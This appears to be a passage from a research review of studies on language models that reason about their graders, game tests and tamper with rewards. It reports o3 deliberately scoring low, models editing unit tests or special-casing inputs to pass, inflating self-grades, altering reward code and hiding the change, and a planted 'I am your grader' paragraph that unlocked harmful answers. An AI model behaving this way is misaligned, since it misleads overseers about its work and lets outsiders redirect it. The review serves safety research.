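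Metagaming became more common during the run, in tests of both capability and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). A narrower category, in which the model says it may be in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the capability tests. In the report-falsifying test, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. The models also searched their surroundings more often for a supposed grader.

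Metagaming does not establish reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model may think about its grader and then ignore or defy it. A reward-seeking model also need not metagame if the task itself describes the grader. Some metagaming is good practice, since a programmer who wonders what hidden tests will check may write better code. Their example of a late o3 checkpoint is harder to excuse. A user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model chose to satisfy the grader and answered 4.

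Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that incentives affect how much models reason in this way. In one test, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment. Reasoning about being in an evaluation increased during training on this test, but not when a low score would block deployment. In another test, the model answers a survey about its desire for power, first privately and then for a safety board. During training, the model considered more possibilities for what the test might reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

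The training between the late checkpoint and the released o3 had very different effects across tests. The table shows the share of samples with metagaming.

| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Answering questions when a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Keeping honest logs under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% |

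In the second test, misbehavior (deliberately scoring low) also rose, from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the third, it fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. o3 may have become honest for good reasons, or it may have learned what graders want in such tests and stopped writing about it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still trying to distinguish these explanations. One way to try would be to implant the belief that graders reward falsified logs. If the released model stayed honest, its honesty would not depend on the grader, at least in that test.

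Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of its coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The two figures are not comparable because they come from different models. Both count only reasoning that the models wrote down.

Models can be wrong about what a grader rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model may correctly recognize an alignment test but conclude that it rewards obedience, when it rewards refusing a dangerous instruction. Without a reward input, the model doesn't see a low reward that would reveal the mistake while it works.

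### Graders inside the network

A model may also think about its grader without writing those thoughts down. Researchers can look for this in the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Højmark and colleagues summarize one such search from Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

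The system card for Claude Fable 5 describes experiments with linear probes, which are simple formulas that read a property off a model's activations. The probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit for reward. Both this distinction and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders grew stronger during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model, changing its activations directly to weaken its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

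The fall in reward matters because a representation can exist without affecting behavior. Here, the model was apparently using what it represented about the grader to earn reward, as one would expect if weight updates strengthen useful beliefs about graders. However, steering may also disturb other abilities that share the same activations, and a model could use knowledge of its grader just to understand what the task requires. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat both findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. We can't infer from either finding what the models would do if satisfying the grader conflicted with what the user wanted.

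### Training a model to obey a claimed grader

o3 became more sensitive to its graders without anyone intending it, but two other experiments deliberately trained models to do what graders were supposed to like.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, with a reward that favored full answers to harmful requests if the request began with a particular paragraph and penalized them otherwise. In the paragraph, the user claims to be one of the model's graders, says that hedging and partial answers get low scores, and asks the model to keep the conversation secret. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to the 313 test requests, with or without the paragraph. After 150 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them with the paragraph and to fewer than 1% without it.

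The model's reasoning gave the grader's preference as a reason to answer in 94% of the harmful answers and mentioned that the conversation might be a test in 22%. The behavior also spread to similar openings, including a paraphrase without the original key words, but it spread less to openings in which the user denied being a grader.

This was a single training run, and the reasoning is weaker evidence than the 94% figure makes it seem, because a model can learn this kind of conditional behavior without any belief about graders. In the same paper's main experiment, the signal was a harmful request rewritten as a math problem, which has nothing to do with graders. After 120 steps, the ordinary gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 92% of these requests.

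The main experiment also gives a reason to distrust the models' explanations. Khursheed and colleagues had taught some models a written set of rules, including one against causing serious harm, before rewarding them for breaking it. These models learned more slowly, but after 120 steps they gave harmful answers nearly as often as the ordinary model. In 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The models thus justified similar behavior differently depending on what they had learned earlier. The model's mention of a grader in the opening paragraph may likewise have been an excuse for behavior that the reward had already strengthened.

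The experiment illustrates a weakness of relying on beliefs about graders. A meta-learner gets its reward reading from its environment, but anyone who can message a language model can claim to be its grader. If training has made the model sensitive to such claims, an outsider can use them to change its behavior.

The other experiment, which Højmark and colleagues cite as closely related to theirs, gives better evidence that beliefs about graders can direct behavior beyond what training rewarded. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden objective so that other teams could practise finding it. They first taught the model, through documents, about supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers in training. They then trained it to satisfy some of these biases, and it went on to satisfy others that it knew about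 only from the documents.

The model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models liked, so a new belief about what they liked was enough to produce new behavior. If it had learned only a collection of separate habits, they would not have extended to biases that training never rewarded. The researchers built the disposition to please reward models on purpose, so their result shows that a language model can acquire it but doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

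## Whether exposing the scorer leads language models to tamper with it

Some coding tasks let a language model open the program that will score its work. Whether the model tampers with this scorer may depend on whether it can see the scorer, whether it can change it, and whether the changed score counts. Measuring the effect of one of these factors requires varying it while keeping the other two the same, which few studies do.

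### A model that grades its own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, varied only whether the score counts. Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward. In their self-grading decision process, the model reads a prompt, writes an answer y and gives it a grade g between 0 and 1. The designers care about the real quality of the answer, but the reward is g.

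Their lemma states when tampering of this kind beats honest work. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a tampering action with a reward of 1 is available in every situation, and that no honest action earns more than r on average, where r is below 1. With a discount factor γ, an agent that tampers at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

which is the highest possible total. An agent that acts honestly once and then does as well as it can earns at most

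r + γ / (1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r, so tampering is better for any γ. The model loses nothing by giving a high grade, whereas pressing the switch on the example bandit used up a pull.

The lemma describes the policy that earns the most reward, which training may not find. It also doesn't predict bad answers, because once the grade is always 1, the reward is the same for every answer and favors neither better nor worse ones.

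Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. A program scored each summary by its overlap with a reference summary. In one condition, the model's own grade was its reward. In another, the model received the same prompts and graded itself, but its reward was the true score. In a control condition, the model did not grade itself.

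When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while the true score stayed at about 0.05. In the control group, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score, was about 0.92 for summaries when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. For the reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward and close to zero or negative otherwise.

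So making the grade count added roughly 0.37 to the inflation on summaries. The other 0.55 is harder to interpret, because the model got no reward for grading accurately and even the control group's summaries scored only 0.20 by overlap. A model that thought its summary was fairly good and gave it 0.7 would count as inflating its grade.

Because the prompts were identical, the model could not tell from its input whether its grade counted. It learned to inflate its grades through weight updates, much as the cleaning robot learned to cover its camera. Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and tamper at the same time. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect the reward, for example to influence whether their developers deploy them.

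### Tests that a model can edit, read or not see

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) varied what the model could see and change. They took coding tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the unit tests to contradict the instructions. For instance, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2 while a test expects 3. They told the model to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. A solution that follows the instructions fails the altered tests, so they counted every pass as cheating.

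Some of the tasks were short programming problems and others came from real software projects. For the software projects, the researchers removed any task where the original human solution or the unchanged code passed the altered tests, which left 349 tasks.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software tasks when one test had a wrong value, but on 2.9% of the short problems with the same kind of error. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

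Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access on the software tasks. The percentages in the table are for tasks with two tests that contradict each other.

| Access to the tests | Can the model see them? | Can editing them pay? | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Yes | Yes | GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, o3 49% |
| Read only | Yes | No | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 |
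| Hidden | No | No | Near zero |

Comparing editable with read-only tests shows the effect of being able to change the scorer, since making the tests read-only removes that way of cheating and leaves the others. Comparing read-only with hidden tests shows the effect of exposure most directly, because only what the model can see changes. Clearly, seeing the tests affects how often models cheat successfully.

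But a model can hardly write code to match a wrong value it has never seen. Hiding the tests removed the opportunity to cheat this way, so we can't infer from the near-zero rate whether the model would have taken it. Zhong and colleagues think most of the few passes with hidden tests came from models writing code general enough to handle unexpected tests. To measure the inclination to cheat, researchers could count attempts, such as searches for the hidden tests, instead of successes.

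Hiding the tests also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks, but giving them read-only access restored their performance. The tests are useful for honest work, just as the reward reading is useful on the example bandit.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 exploited its scoring more often on tasks where the scoring was more visible. It did so in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30% or more. On RE-Bench, the model could read the entire scoring function, which may have made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to consider bypassing it. However, METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and that they use different supporting software, so the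 comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the scorer.

Agents that can't see their scorer may try to find out about it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to understand how their scorer worked.

Other coding studies use hidden tests only to catch cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) withholds 30% of the test cases, up to ten, from the model and flags a solution that passes only the visible ones as possible cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) adds that such a result isn't proof by itself, since an honest attempt can have a bug that the visible tests miss. Every model in these studies can see some of the tests, so the cheating rates don't show what would happen if a model saw none.

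### Instructions, second attempts and a way to stop

In most of their experiments, Zhong and colleagues let the model submit up to ten solutions and told it which tests had failed. This feedback is the closest thing here to the reward input of a memory-based meta-learner. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions raised cheating on the contradictory software tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. The effect is small, and it combines seeing the results with having more chances to cheat.

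The instructions sometimes had a much larger effect. The table shows how often GPT-5 cheated on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Tasks | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | From loose to strict instructions | 92% | 1% |
| Software projects | From strict to looser instructions | 54% | 66% |
| Software projects | Model may stop and ask for human help | 54% | 9% |

All versions of the instructions told the model not to modify the tests. The strictest version also told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. o3 still cheated on 33% of the short problems under the strictest version, compared with more than 85% under the loosest.

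Letting the model stop also reduced o3's cheating on the software projects, from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 had the same access to the tests with and without this option, so much of their cheating seems to have depended on having no approved way to give up. If their main goal had been to pass the tests, they would have had little reason to stop. However, a reward-seeking model, of the kind that Højmark and colleagues tested for, might interpret the option as a sign that the grader now favored stopping.

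Asking a model not to cheat does not always work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, collects several examples. In one comparison, the rate of cheating was 80% both with the original prompt and with an added request not to cheat. It was 70% with a request not to "reward hack", and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

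### Gridworlds in which the model sees no score

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small simulated worlds, into text. In five of them, one program calculates an ordinary reward and another calculates a hidden reward for what the designers actually wanted. Çağatan and Zhao call the ordinary reward "observed", but their prompts contain no reward. The model sees a map, the available moves and sometimes its recent history, but no description of the task. The study therefore shows how models can behave without exposure to the scorer, but it doesn't test whether exposure changes their behavior.

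In the tomato world, the program counts tomatoes that look watered, and a bucket on the map can make all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini, without training on these worlds, got an ordinary reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41. This resembles the behavior of the agent that taped pictures of diamonds to its camera. But the model had no information about how the program counted tomatoes, so it may have used the bucket without intending to fool the program. In another world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward for not resisting shutdown, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

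In another world, taking a shortcut incurs a penalty in the ordinary reward only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always subtracts the penalty. All four models took the shortcut both with and without the supervisor. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in ordinary reward and 13.39 in hidden reward, but this gap arises because the ordinary reward omits the penalty when the supervisor is absent. It does not show that the model took advantage of the supervisor's absence.

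Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on the ordinary reward. The table gives approximate results for the supervisor world and for Boat Race, where the designers want the agent to complete laps of a track.

| World and model size | Hidden reward before | Hidden reward after | Ordinary reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, 7 billion parameters (two of three runs) | −56 | 10 | 25 |
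| Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 | 25 | 40 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −23 | 0 | 22 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −29 | 0 | 22 |

Training raised both rewards from similar, very low levels, but raised the ordinary reward more. In Boat Race, the models learned to step on and off a single rewarded tile instead of completing laps. This is gaming a badly designed reward, not tampering, and the models learned it without seeing a reward.

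Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, because the models never tried completing laps. They tested finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history and a bonus for varied output, but none of these solved the problem. More exploration might not have helped much in Boat Race, though. The larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without training, and its ordinary reward was about 24, barely more than the 22 for stepping back and forth. A model that discovered laps would therefore have earned little extra reward by switching to them.

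Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden reward of −9 in Boat Race when the prompt stated no goal and 22 when the prompt included an instruction to complete laps. A large part of that model's failure therefore came from the lack of a stated goal.

### The 2024 reward-tampering study

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), an influential early study from Anthropic, gave every model the same access to a reward program and varied the models' previous training. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehavior, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the model access to what they described as its own reward code, which they had never trained it to edit.

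The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried in 100,000 trials, so its true rate was probably below 3 in 100,000. For these models, being able to see and edit the reward code was not enough to cause tampering. Practice at milder cheating made tampering somewhat more likely, but it remained rare.

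Anthropic's researchers also trained a model not to be sycophantic, which substantially reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. They acknowledged that the setup was artificial, because they had told the model it was in training and given it a private place to reason. They made no claim about how models then in use would behave.

People who read the transcripts raised a more serious objection. The function in the reward file always returned −10. In many of the counted cases, the model treated this as a mistake and tried to fix it so that training could work, and it often told the user about the change. The researchers later added a note that several of the seven covered-up cases seemed to be honest but confused attempts at the task. They still considered the edits objectionable because the user had only asked how many training steps had taken place.

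Some transcripts contained a plan to get more reward, so the study is still evidence that tampering can arise from training on milder cheating. But fewer than 45 of the attempts were deliberate. The file also could not have been the program actually training the model, so the study can't show how models respond when tampering increases the reward they are trained on.

### Models that know about the weaknesses

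MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic told models about several ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or through invented documents. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on tasks where those methods worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute could not check this on Anthropic's own models, so in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* they repeated the experiment with four open models, two Olmo 3 and two gpt-oss. Their prompts described the weaknesses but asked the model not to exploit them.

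| Source of the information | Olmo 3 models | gpt-oss models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Learned to cheat in most runs | Learned to cheat in most runs |
| About 70,000 documents | Learned to cheat | Did not learn to cheat |
| Documents and prompt | Learned to cheat | Learned to cheat |

The difference between the last two rows for gpt-oss is some of the best evidence that information about a scorer can matter. The tasks offered the same opportunities and reward for cheating, and the main change was that the prompt described the weaknesses. But the combined version resulted from a configuration error and had only two runs per model.

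The information may have worked by making the models more likely to cheat successfully a first time, because reinforcement learning can strengthen cheating only after a model has cheated at least once. Before this training began to reward cheating, the models had learned about the weaknesses from the documents but were mostly no more likely to exploit them, except when the prompt mildly encouraged it.

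Golechha and colleagues found serious misbehavior in some of the models that had learned to cheat. One Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in a test designed to tempt it to, but rates were not consistently high across models or tests. In two models, the documents alone increased misbehavior before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found, so some of the later misbehavior may come from reading about cheating.

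Some models were also penalized during training for moving too far from their original behavior. These models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Counting tampering from the models' reasoning would have missed many of these cases.

### When models are slow to exploit a visible weakness

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tried to induce reward hacking so that it could study ways to prevent it. For *Investigating reward hacking*, it built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of weakness in their scoring. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the weakness.

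Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning in many variations of the setup, learned to exploit the scorer's weaknesses very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for them. In one run, the gap between the weak scorer's scores and those of a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent exploits were honest solutions with bugs that the weak scorer had missed. The models did not cheat much, even though cheating earned reward and the hints were visible.

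The researchers then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for weaknesses, Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b each found about 35% of them. Without that request, gpt-oss-20b still exploited about 25%, while Qwen 3 32B exploited less than 5%. The effect of exposing a scorer may therefore depend heavily on the model, even when models are about equally able to find exploits.

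Qwen 3 4B, a smaller model from the same family, learned to cheat much faster in another coding environment. Every problem had the same loophole, which let a solution replace the program's tests with its own. The prompt named the scoring function but did not mention the loophole. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps with the loophole open, it cheated successfully on about 79% of the test problems.

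A copy trained without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time. Its training prompts apparently did not mention the scoring function either, so the two copies differed in both what they saw and what was rewarded. But the model that cheated 0.09% of the time did see the function's name, so seeing the name alone clearly had little effect. In a single run with a prompt that explained more about how the scoring function should behave, cheating reached only about 21%.

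The contrast with EleutherAI's results probably comes from how often the same trick worked. When every problem had the same loophole, a trick found by chance worked on all of them, and training could reinforce it quickly. A trick that worked on one problem often failed on the next when there were 26 kinds of weakness, and the Qwen models seem to have been poor at carrying a general habit of looking for weaknesses from one problem to another.
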